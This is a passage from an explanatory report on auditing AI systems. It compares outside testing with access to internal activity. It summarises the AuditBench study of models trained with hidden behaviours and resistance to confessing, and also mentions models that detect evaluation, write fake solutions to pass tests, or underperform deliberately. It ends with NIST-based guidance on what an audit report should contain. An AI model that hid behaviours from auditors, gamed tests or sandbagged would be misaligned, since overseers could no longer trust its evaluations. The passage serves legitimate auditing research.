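The main reply to the argument for deeper access is that outside tests apply to every system, whereas a method for reading internal activity must be adapted to each network. Manek's results suggest that this adaptation is difficult even within one model family. The difference between evaluation and deployment was clearest 96% of the way through the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only 2% of the way through those of the 14B model. An auditor who examined the same relative depth in both would miss the strongest signal in at least one of them.

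The fault may also lie outside the model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a workplace support chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another company's service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply. The employee's passing remark ends up as a formal report. An auditor with the open model's weights could study it without finding the cause, because the mistake occurred in the other company's service. A test of the whole application would reveal the unwanted report but, as Neumann and Singh point out, would not explain what caused it. For that, the auditor would need records of what passed between the components.

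### What AuditBench found

AuditBench lets researchers compare the two kinds of access directly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and combined each with a weaker or a stronger form of training against confessing. An automated investigator then examined the models as follows:

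1. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most set-ups it also had one extra tool.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
3. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right.
4. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

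With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked from outside, and each used a second model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool | What the target model did | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Answered the investigator's messages | 35.5% |
| Varied text completion | Continued plain text with no chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Varied user sampling | Wrote the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
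| Varied prefilling | Continued a reply that somebody else had begun | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering (internal) | Answered while the tool pushed its activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools clearly helped in only one group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Their average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. It barely changed for models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points in the two groups with the stronger training. The gain of 6.7 points comes from 14 models. The 16 runs on each model are repeats, like different wordings of one request, so they add less information than the same number of independent tests would. Six of the 14 models were also used to develop the tools, which may have improved the result.

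Internal tools did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. Chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 runs, and a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language raised that to 14. But varied prefilling, which doesn't use the model's internals, identified it in 15.

These results weaken the claim that internal access always gives auditors an advantage, but they don't settle the dispute. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how well one agent used each tool, and it often used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never tried it. When the output of an internal tool suggested a link to programming competitions, the agent failed to work out that the model was writing fake solutions to pass the tests. A more skilled auditor might have learned more from the same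 evidence. The earlier experiments with human auditors that Sheshadri and colleagues cite also gave mixed results. In one study, three of four teams uncovered a hidden goal. In another, outside access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

The outside tools need no access to internal activity, but they also require more than an ordinary endpoint. Prefilling and text completion work only if the supplier lets the auditor control how the conversation reaches the model, and asking a model to write the user's next message relies on its chat template. A regulator who can only type into a refund form couldn't use any of them. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

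An auditor with outside access can therefore support a claim about how often a system broke the refund policy under stated conditions. A claim that the system has no hidden behaviour needs much stronger evidence than outside testing can provide, and these experiments give little reason to think current internal tools can provide it.

### What the report should contain

Guidance on reporting is still provisional. NIST released the most relevant document, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers'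 findings on the reliability of agents.

The NIST centre that wrote the draft is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November 2026 it published another draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI systems help people do things. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also covers automated tests but leaves out how to interpret the results.

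NIST's draft has three parts: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. An audit report can follow the same order. For the refund system, it might contain the following:

| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The requirement, the pass mark and the date the auditor fixed them | Wrong approvals on at most 1% of requests. Pass if there are at most four in 1,000. Fixed on 2 November |
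| Objective | Where the requests came from and how many are independent | 1,000 requests drawn at random from last year's, one wording each |
| Running | The system tested and the access the auditor had | The full refund agent, with the saved configuration. Replies and action logs, no weights |
| Running | The harness, scaffold, settings and limits | The shop's own scaffold, default temperature, no token limit reached |
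| Running | Any sign that could reveal the test | Half the prompts mentioned staff reviews and half did not |
| Results | Counts and intervals, with unreadable replies and exclusions | Three wrong approvals (0.3%), plausible rate up to 0.8%. Two unreadable replies, which staff checked by hand |
| Results | Conditions that the test did not cover | Languages other than English, and failures of the payment service |

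Another analyst can use the counts to recalculate the interval or apply a different pass mark. If the auditor also compares two systems, the report should give the number of requests on which only one succeeded, because McNemar's test requires more than the two overall scores.

The conclusion should then claim no more than the table supports. In this example, the auditor can write that the tested configuration met the 1% limit when the payment service was working and the requests were in English and similar to last year's. "The system complies with the refund policy" would be too broad, because the test didn't measure wrong denials.
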